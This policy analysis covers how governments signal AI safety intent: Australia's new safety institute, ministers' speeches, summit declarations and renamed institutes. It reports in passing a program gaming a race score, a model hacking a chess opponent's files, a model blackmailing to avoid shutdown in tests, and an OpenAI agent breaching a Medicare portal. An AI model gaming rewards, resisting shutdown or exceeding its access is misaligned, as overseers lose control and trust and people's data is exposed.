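The government announced an institute on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after Seoul. Officials later released some of their advice under freedom-of-information law, including the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing for Tim Ayres, who had succeeded Husic. They cleared the briefing the day before the announcement. They wrote it for a minister and marked it for cabinet use, so they weren't trying to impress the public. That makes it better evidence of the government's reasoning than a speech would be, although civil servants also like to present decisions in a good light.

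Officials told Ayres that the announcement would "reaffirm Australia's commitment to collaborate with international partners on AI safety", and named the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. They added that it would fall in AI Week, which the government's National AI Centre hosts, and coincide with an employers' event on AI at the National Press Club. They had supplied draft talking points and a draft media release on 20 and 21 November at the request of the minister's office.

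The government told the public less about its international promises. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton mentioned AI Week and the International Network but none of the three declarations, and they gave no budget. This was the obvious place for ministers to claim credit for keeping the Seoul pledge, if they wanted it. The declarations seem to have been more useful to officials as a justification than to ministers as a way to win public support.

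The released briefing doesn't show whether the declarations led to the institute. Officials removed cabinet material and internal advice before releasing it, so the main reason for creating the institute may be among the deletions. The remaining text shows that officials saw the announcement as a way to reaffirm old commitments, but the government may have created the institute for other reasons.

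Another plausible explanation is that the government wanted an institute to show that it was still doing something about safety. Officials called the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", and the National AI Plan came out a week after the announcement. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relied on existing law instead of Husic's general guardrails, with industry codes for online safety and reviews of copyright and healthcare rules.

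Campaigners claimed some of the credit. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Australians for AI Safety said that the government was "delivering on its commitments" and responding to calls dating back to 2023. Sadler was the group's spokesperson, so this is a lead to follow up rather than independent evidence.

The most ambitious promise in the announcement was that the institute would have the capability to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". techpartner.news ran this promise as its headline, *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, and quoted a union representative who hoped the institute would hold developers accountable. But by February 2026, officials were telling Charlton that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The two statements are compatible if "capability"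 means giving expert advice to the regulators who do have powers, though someone who heard only the announcement would have expected more than that.

### Money and a start date

The government funded the institute in its mid-year budget update that December. In their February briefing, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 with no end date. The first four years average A$7.45 million, so the institute should stay about the same size. This is an instalment cost, and a government that wanted only the announcement could have provided two years' money and let it run out.

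The money pays for a branch of the industry department with four teams. One tracks emerging risks, another tests advanced models, a third advises agencies and regulators, and the fourth monitors what they do in response. The National AI Centre passes the institute's findings on to industry and the public.

The institute opened a little late. techpartner.news had reported that it would be operational in "early 2026", and officials planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that it started on 2 June, with the launch announced at the AFR AI Summit in Canberra. The government opened the institute as it had said it would, and missing an internal target by a month is minor for a new government body.

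Ministers announced both the decision and the opening when audiences had already gathered to hear about AI. The events may have been deadlines that hurried officials along, but ministers also hold back finished work until they have an audience, and we can't tell from the dates alone which happened here.

### What Charlton said and promised

Five weeks after the institute opened, Charlton spoke at the second Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* notes that the industry department was now a sponsor and includes a disclaimer that the views expressed were not necessarily the Commonwealth's.

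His speech mixed reports of what the government had already done, promises about what it would do, and framing. Framing tells listeners how to think about a subject without committing the speaker to do anything.

| What Charlton said | Kind of claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The institute is already testing frontier models with technical partners | Report | A denial from the partners |
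| Australia signed agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes in May | Report | A denial from either government |
| Kate Conroy leads the institute, and Paul Salmon joins in July to lead its safety science research | Report | The staff list |
| A research project on alignment should have results later in 2026 | Promise | No results by the end of December |
| Laws will get new powers and tougher enforcement where they need them | Promise | Very little, since the government judges the need |
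| Unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure | Framing | Nothing, since he attached no rule to it |
| Safety enables the AI opportunity and is not a brake on it | Framing | Nothing in the near future |

The reports are the most informative part. A minister who invented an agreement with the British would soon be caught, so listeners can believe him without judging his sincerity. The exact wording still matters. Officials had planned *in-house* testing by April, but Charlton claimed only testing "with technical partners", though the institute may well have had both.

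He also described two research projects. In the first, the institute and the Gradient Institute are studying what happens when many AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where congestion can build up even though every driver follows the rules. The second, led by the national science agency CSIRO, is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The alignment project has the only deadline in the speech, and it is a soft one. Charlton said "We expect to see results" later in the year, which could mean a major paper or a short progress note.

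Much of the rest of the speech was framing, which Charlton did well. He described a boat-racing program that drove in circles because circling earned more points than finishing, and a model that hacked its chess opponent's files when it was losing. In a simulated company, another model used blackmail in 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. He added that nobody had observed such blackmail in the real world. He concluded that governments should act while misbehaviour was "still confined to the testing lab".

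This was already out of date. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't find out until September, so Charlton can't have known how close the risk was.

He also committed to less than his comparison with aircraft suggested. He said that Australia doesn't let planes fly without an airworthiness certificate and shouldn't let unaligned AI run critical systems. An aviation regulator can ground a plane, but the institute he was describing can't stop anyone from using a model.

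Charlton's argument about trust makes his government's motives harder to judge. When he announced the institute in June, he cited surveys in which only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks and 78% worried about its negative effects. If people won't use what they don't trust, even a government that cares only about adoption has a reason to fund a safety institute. That is a good argument for having one, but it makes the institute weaker evidence that ministers worry about losing control of AI.

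### The audience asks for money

Charlton announced no new funding. Weatherall, who attended the forum, called the institute a critical step but questioned whether its budget was enough, and reported strong support there for a significant increase. Under the signalling model, an audience should accept the speech and ask about the budget, which is roughly what this one did.

Weatherall gives the budget as A$29.4 million over four years, compared with A$29.8 million in the department's briefing. The gap is about 1% and doesn't affect the comparisons. The department's figure is better to use because officials were telling their own minister what they had received.

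Weatherall compared the Australian institute's budget with those of its counterparts in Britain, Singapore and Canada. Britain allocated about A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, roughly 15 times the Australian total. Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year, and Canada's gets about A$50 million over five years, or A$10 million a year. Australia's budget is the smallest of the four, at A$7.45 million a year. But Canada has about 50% more people, so Australia spends slightly more per head. Spending per head isn't an ideal measure, though, because testing a model costs the same whatever the country's population.

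People at an AI safety forum are likely to want more money for AI safety, and some of them would probably receive part of it. The Gradient Institute, for example, was already working with the government's institute. But attendees also know better than most what the work costs, so their support for a larger budget should be taken seriously. It would be more persuasive with an estimate of what the government's institute can't do on A$7 million a year.

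### What changed after July

Eight days after Charlton's speech, the prime minister announced much more. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department with immediate effect. It also promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. The most detailed standards were for large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid.

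Charlton had not mentioned the office or the standards at the forum, so even a close reader of his speech would have missed the biggest change in Australian AI policy that month. Junior ministers don't usually reveal the prime minister's announcements in advance, which limits what listeners can learn from their speeches.

The July release also promised priorities for consumer safety within weeks. *AI Consumer safety priorities* set them out before the end of the month. Rowland, Wells and four other ministers signed the statement, and their portfolios included communications, workplace relations and competition. This fitted Charlton's account of a government pursuing AI safety through every relevant agency. Journalists could also see from the names which ministers to question.

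His account of who would enforce the rules didn't last as long. At the forum, Charlton had defended relying on existing regulators, who already understood their sectors, and called the result "faster rules". On 10 November the government said it would create a dedicated AI safety regulator. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties", and that companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Information Age added that the institute would do the evaluations, and that the government expected to give more details of its standards by the end of the year.

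Kate Chaney thought in July that Charlton's speech pointed to new powers. She was right that they were coming, but neither the speech nor the forum seems to have produced them. The government ordered a rapid review after learning of the OpenAI breach and accepted all 18 recommendations. The prime minister said when announcing the plan that such an incident "can't be allowed to happen again". The July plans might still have led to new safety powers without the breach, but nothing Charlton said suggested a new regulator.

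The institute's budget doesn't seem to have changed. Albanese and his colleagues named no extra money for it in July, and press reports of the November plan mention none, although the institute will have more models to assess. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked about the people who would do the testing: "Where are those people in the plan?" His members have an interest in those jobs, but the question is fair. Until the government pays for the extra staff, it has only promised the institute a larger role.

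### Narayan in London

In Britain, money followed a minister's speech much sooner. Narayan gave the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), at Imperial College London on 12 October. It was his first since the prime minister raised the post of AI minister to Cabinet level, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

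Narayan began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the story to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Asking how many inspectors he would pay for is therefore a good way to judge his own speech.

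Like Charlton, Narayan was most informative when reporting. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This mattered because the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. Google or the White House could have contradicted him the same day if he was wrong. He also said that two government pilots had used AI to find and fix more than a thousand security weaknesses.

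His promises were vaguer. "We will legislate wherever necessary" leaves the government to decide whether a law is needed, as does Charlton's line about stronger laws. LBC reported that the government would "explore" strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

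Less than two weeks later the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates the statement to 24 October, four days before the annual budget update, while Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates it to 23 October. The extra money for the institute is about half the amount Weatherall reported from the 2025 spending review. The government already employed over a hundred technical experts there, so the pledge also added to a series of earlier instalments.

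The speech is unlikely to have caused the funding. Officials usually settle a budget over weeks or months, and Narayan probably knew the money was coming or was still arguing for it. Other pressures had been building since the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. That was surely too late to explain the amount of funding, though it made that week a good time for ministers to announce it.

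However, a speech can signal what a government will do without causing it. Anyone who took Narayan's emphasis on institutions as a hint about the budget would have been right. Polo's objection still stood after the money arrived, because paying more people to test models doesn't put any new duty on the companies that build them.

### Solomon in Ottawa

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa on 3 December that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would receive C$2 million for research on cyber defence. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he also wanted a global AI safety board set up "very quickly". Asked whether the board was confirmed, he replied, "We're working with our allies."

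The C$2 million research grant is a much more credible commitment than the board. It puts money towards a stated purpose, but the sum is only 4% of the C$50 million that, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), the institute received in Canada's recent AI strategy. Almost any government could afford it, and it was especially easy to justify days after an attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The board had no announced budget, and none of the grant would fund it. It had also made no visible progress since September, when Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* noted that nobody had yet launched or announced such a body.

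Solomon had given a stronger signal in Montreal on 16 September, when he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero. LawZero is the non-profit of Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI poses an existential risk. Asked about that risk at the same conference, Solomon said only, "We take all the risks seriously." Almost any minister could have said that, but few would have put that much money behind Bengio. Still, C$300 million is a maximum, and a government that cared only about building up Montreal's AI industry might have made the same investment.

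## What declarations, refusals and names signal

Unlike a minister's speech, a summit declaration has to satisfy every government that signs it, so its wording is a poor guide to what any one of them intends. A refusal to sign can reveal more, particularly when a government turns down one text and accepts another a year later. Governments also signal their priorities through the names of their summits and institutes, and since 2025 several have dropped the word "safety".

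### How governments agree on a text

European Union papers give an unusually clear account of how diplomats bargained over the Paris text, because the European Commission needed member states' approval before it could endorse the text for the EU. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Commission submitted a revised version on 4 February. All the member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

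Diplomats bracket any passage they can't settle and leave it for the leaders, as Worldcrunch explains. In Paris, at least one sentence got weaker at this late stage. The draft of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has participants working "towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the signed version, they only took note of other efforts and discussions. That requires no work, while a mapping might have shown which risks no institution was responsible for.

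The New Delhi declaration hardly changed in its last days. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February 2026, matches the final text apart from small corrections. It lists "A, B and C" in place of the signatories. The wording was settled by the time leaders arrived, but they could still choose whether to add their country's name.

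Since any government can withhold its name, the least willing one limits what the rest can agree. Suppose wording could be ranked from weak to strong. The host offers a draft of strength h, and each government i will sign anything up to strength tᵢ. The strongest text that everyone will sign is then

s = min(h, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Three governments with limits of 8, 6 and 5 can agree on a text of strength 5, if the host's draft is at least that strong. Adding a fourth government with a limit of 2 would lower the text to 2, but adding one with a limit of 7 would change nothing. If the host's draft has a strength of only 3, the result is at most 3, even if every guest would accept more. Real negotiators have more room because a government may accept a paragraph it dislikes in exchange for one it wants, which is one reason declarations cover so many subjects.

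None of the summit texts has legal force. The EU treated both the Paris and New Delhi declarations as "non-binding instruments", the latter in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). But signing can still give campaigners a text to quote, as Sadler did in Australia, and it can create a deadline. In Seoul, ministers looked forward to the final version of the International AI Safety Report before the Paris summit, and the team already writing it published it in time. The ministers also had "the ambition" of developing proposals by then on when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, but they had named nobody to write them, and the Paris statement contains none.

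### What the governments signed

The summits produced five main texts, because leaders and ministers issued separate ones in Seoul.

| Text | Who signed | Severe risks | What signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | To identify shared risks, build policies based on risk and support research |
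| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None described | To support safety institutes and promote cooperation between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risk and share testing practices |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | None described | To continue work on transparency and information integrity, and start a UN dialogue on governance |
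| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None described | To continue cooperating, while taking note of voluntary schemes |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is notable because China and the United States both agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories were more cautious about committing to action. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and the text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, so a government that later did nothing could say that action hadn't been appropriate.

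The ministers' statement in Seoul was much more specific than the leaders' declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers were concerned about models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state groups in making chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that might escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They recognised that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage these risks and promoting outside testing of models developed in their countries. An official who wanted to propose a testing law could use this text more easily than any of the others.

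The Paris statement's only sentence on risk is about information integrity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* called the leaked version "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments". In *The Paris AI Summit*, however, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from safety "rhetoric" about existential threats, but still considered the summit a missed opportunity. The statement was also firmer than Bletchley's on some economic matters. eTrade for all pointed to its call to avoid market concentration and its claim that countries "must" own their transition strategies, where diplomats would usually write "should".

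The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains a phrase that closely resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters may have worked from the older text, or the resemblance may just reflect how diplomats write. The newer phrase refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and calls understanding them "important" instead of "especially urgent".

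### Counting the words

The table below shows how often four words appear per 1,000 words of text, counted by hand for this reference. The count includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but leaves out titles, section headings and lists of signatories. The Seoul figures cover only the leaders' declaration. The Paris figures come from the draft of 7 February, which differs slightly from the signed statement.

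| Text | Length in words | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Innovation" | "Inclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Seoul (leaders) | 682 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Paris (draft) | 789 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

"Risk" is used less often at each summit, and "safety" disappears in New Delhi, as Anda Bologa also noted in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. "Innovation" didn't take their place; its rate has also fallen slightly since Seoul. The most striking word in New Delhi is "voluntary", which occurs ten times, or 11.2 times per 1,000 words, about as often as the leaders in Seoul used "safety".

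These numbers are small enough that a single sentence can change them. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris draft come from a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In Seoul the leaders preferred "inclusivity" to "inclusive", and counting both words would raise their rate from 2.9 to 7.3. More importantly, the count doesn't distinguish "we resolve to act" from "we take note". It also leaves out the ministers' statement in Seoul, which contains the strongest text on severe risk in the series.

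### Whether longer lists mean weaker texts

The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations rose from 28 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi, while severe risk disappeared from the texts. The New Delhi declaration has the weakest text and, by any count, the most endorsements. Its totals vary because governments kept joining. Dawn reported 86 countries, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* lists 91 countries and organisations.

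Bologa thinks the breadth was "by design", because the declaration consists of shared resources, playbooks and principles that create no firm expectations about testing or liability. The embassy's list of signatories supports her view, since it includes pairs of governments that agree on little else: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba.

The extra signatories did not necessarily weaken the text. In Seoul, 27 ministers agreed on far more specific language about severe risk than ten leaders did. The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, had both already accepted the language on catastrophe at Bletchley.

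The host's own draft is at least as good an explanation. If France and India offered little about severe risk to begin with, even a small group of willing governments would have signed a weak declaration, unless they insisted on adding to it. Each host's first draft could settle this by showing whether there was stronger wording to remove, but the available drafts are too late. Transformer's *Leaked* published a Paris version dated 30 January that already barely mentioned AI risks, but delegations had been discussing drafts for at least two weeks by then.

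### China in Seoul

China signed the declaration at Bletchley but neither of the Seoul texts. Its absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration means little, because that text came from the same small group that had met without China on Bletchley's second day. The ministers' statement is a better test. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Brazil, China and Ireland also signed that statement.

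A missing name is weak evidence of a government's views unless the government explains itself or someone else reports that it was asked and declined. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have given a public reason for not signing the statement. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list, so China's absence alone doesn't show that it rejected the statement, though its rivalry with the United States makes that reading easy. Ireland may have thought the EU's signature was enough. China later signed in both Paris and New Delhi, so it hadn't given up on the summits.

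### The United States in Paris

The American refusal in Paris was much easier to interpret, and people at the summit could have expected it, because Transformer had reported the week before that American officials were unlikely to sign. The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says it reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Those objections have little to do with the text's strength on safety, which was plainly not excessive.

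Vance's speech came closest to an official explanation. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that its growth helps workers. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things like power plants and chip factories.

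Vance also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states. DW quotes him as saying that accepting it "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China signed the declaration that his government turned down. His speech therefore combined an objection to regulation with an appeal to buy American, and listeners who took it only as an argument about safety missed some of what he wanted from them.

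Vance risked little at home by giving the speech, so it was weak evidence of his government's plans by itself, but the government did act on it. Four months later the Commerce Department told its AI institute to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It is harder to show that Vance reset the global agenda, as the R Street Institute claimed on the day of the speech. France had broadened the summit well before he arrived, and Bologa sees the change of emphasis as gradual, starting in Seoul.

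### Britain's explanation

Britain also refused to sign the text, but for a different reason. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal with "harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, repeated this explanation almost word for word and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

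Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, saying "this is about our own national interest". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe AI at risk. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

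Britain's official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement was that the text was too thin on security and governance. If that was why it refused, it should have had similar objections to the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions "potential security aspects" without describing any and says less about global governance than the Paris statement did. Britain signed the declaration, and so did the United States, as MeriTalk reported.

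This makes the suspicion about the United States more plausible but doesn't prove it. Britain may have decided that a text with so little in it wasn't worth a quarrel with India, or that vague language about governance did no harm if it created no new process. The official reason also has some support, because three days after the Paris summit the British government put security at the centre of its own AI institute. Ministers can care about national security and also want to stay close to Washington, and either would have been a reason to refuse.

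The American change of position is easier to explain, because the New Delhi text leaves out the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "multilateral", which fit the reported objections in Paris. It instead includes a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty" and repeated assurances that everything is voluntary. The United States didn't have to accept anything that Vance had opposed, so its signature reflects a change in the declaration more than a change in American views.

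### The titles of the summits

Vance treated the title of a summit as a signal too. In a clip that Shivaram (2025) broadcast on American public radio, he said AI safety "was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, saw the change from the "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit" as perhaps the best illustration of how far governments' interest had fallen. She suggested possible causes, including new governments, other urgent priorities and stronger competition over AI.

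The French can't have chosen the word "Action" for their summit's name in response to Donald Trump's election in November 2024. The declaration that leaders issued in Seoul that May already referred to the coming "AI Action Summit" in France.

Seoul dropped "safety" from its title before Paris did, yet ministers there wrote the most detailed text on severe risk. The change in title did not mean that Seoul addressed safety less than Bletchley had.

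The New Delhi summit's title was a better guide to its host's priorities. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the "AI Impact Summit" as India broadening the focus from frontier risks to AI's effects on development. A host that mainly wants to discuss AI's benefits has no reason to hide this in the title. The planned title for the Geneva summit, "AI Summit", does not indicate any priority.

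### Britain's institute changes its name

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later he told MPs in a statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

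But the same press release announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". If the institute had never focused on these, the statement didn't change its work, but it signalled to an American audience that British testers weren't policing what chatbots may say.

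Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the new name as a hint that Britain, like the United States, would pursue innovation without much regulation. It expected the institute to stop working on the risks of AI and turn to cybersecurity and crime. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* contradicts that. Kyle said that the institute's scientists still "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". That same week, the Paris summit had approved a statement that did not mention loss of control.

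The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected instead to the government's turn towards defence and national security, where AI Now thought frontier models carried significant risks of their own. The new partnerships support this reading better than Computing's. On the available evidence, the UK institute kept its work on severe risks and added more on crime and defence. It was still testing the newest models in October 2026, according to Narayan.

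### The American institute and the International Network

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

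The tasks Lutnick listed for CAISI were less dramatic than the quotation. It would stay inside the national standards agency, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Kyle had given the British institute much the same subjects. But Lutnick also wanted CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. His list doesn't mention loss of control. That might still come under "demonstrable risks", since the three examples aren't exhaustive, but American officials didn't commit to studying it, whereas Kyle had.

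Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a pivot from public accountability and reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) presented the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Each view fits part of the list, which could reasonably reassure people worried about AI-assisted biological weapons but gave those worried about losing control of AI reason for concern.

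Changing a name is easy, so a new name can't show on its own how committed a government is, though it does show which audience ministers want to please. "Security" suited the defence officials listening to Kyle in Munich, and "innovation" suited an administration that had just made opportunity its theme in Paris. Comparing the old and new lists of tasks, and then checking which tests the staff run, is a better way to find out whether the work has changed.

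The International Network was the next to drop "safety" from its name. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's technology department, the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement keep pace with AI. The release contains the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

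Officials described much the same activity as before, which was sharing methods for testing advanced models. The old name had also become inaccurate, since neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute. A neutral scientific name was probably easier for the Americans to accept, though no official gave that as a reason. Australia, by contrast, had announced its AI Safety Institute only a couple of weeks earlier. Its ministers wanted to win the trust of a worried public, and "safety" was still the obvious word for that audience.

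## Whether companies keep the pledges they make at summits

Staff at a government testing institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them or a law requires it. Summit hosts have therefore asked companies for pledges, in addition to the declarations that governments sign. Some of these pledges are easier to check than a declaration because they commit a company to publishing a document by an agreed date.

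### Publicity, a promise and a deadline

The host of a summit offers a company publicity, a place beside heads of government and a reputation for responsibility. In return, the company makes a public promise, which gives the host something to announce. The next summit then serves as the deadline, since journalists and campaigners will ask what became of the promise. In 2023, Britain made the Bletchley summit itself the deadline. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and seven companies did so.

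No court can enforce such a promise. A company that considers only its own interests will weigh the cost of keeping it against the damage of being caught breaking it. Suppose that keeping the promise costs k, that a known breach would do damage L to the company's reputation, and that outsiders have a chance p of noticing. The company keeps the promise if

k < pL

A deadline makes a broken pledge more likely to be noticed, because many people check on the same day. A safety policy is easy to write, and anyone can see whether it exists. Giving government testers access is more demanding, since it can delay a launch, and outsiders seldom learn whether a company did it. Halting work on a valuable model would be a much bigger sacrifice than either. We should therefore expect companies to publish documents, to be slower to give access, and, when competition gets tougher, to abandon promises to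 halt work. A developer that is itself worried about the risks will keep more of its promises than this predicts, but the record since 2023 fits the prediction fairly well.

### The Bletchley understanding on testing

Sunak's statement on the testing session at Bletchley left open which models the companies would share, how early, and what kind of access the testers would get.

Six months after the Bletchley summit, people disagreed about whether the companies had kept their word. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment, and that, according to Politico in late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access. The agreement was so loose that a company could delay access without clearly breaking it.

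Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access under an earlier set of pledges. The department replied that the new agreements, reached in Seoul that day, "speak for themselves".

Written agreements between one company and one institute seem to have worked better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points to memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute, which let it test their models directly. Companies also don't always choose to withhold access, since the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from the British testers.

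### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a much fuller pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They were a more international group than the small one at Bletchley, with companies from countries including China, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

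Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer will recognise severe risks in its models and what it will then do about them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight duties:

1. Assess the risks of frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
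2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks within those thresholds, including how it will protect its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy the model.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.
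5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the commitments.
7. Tell the public how it is carrying them out, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing its models and its framework.

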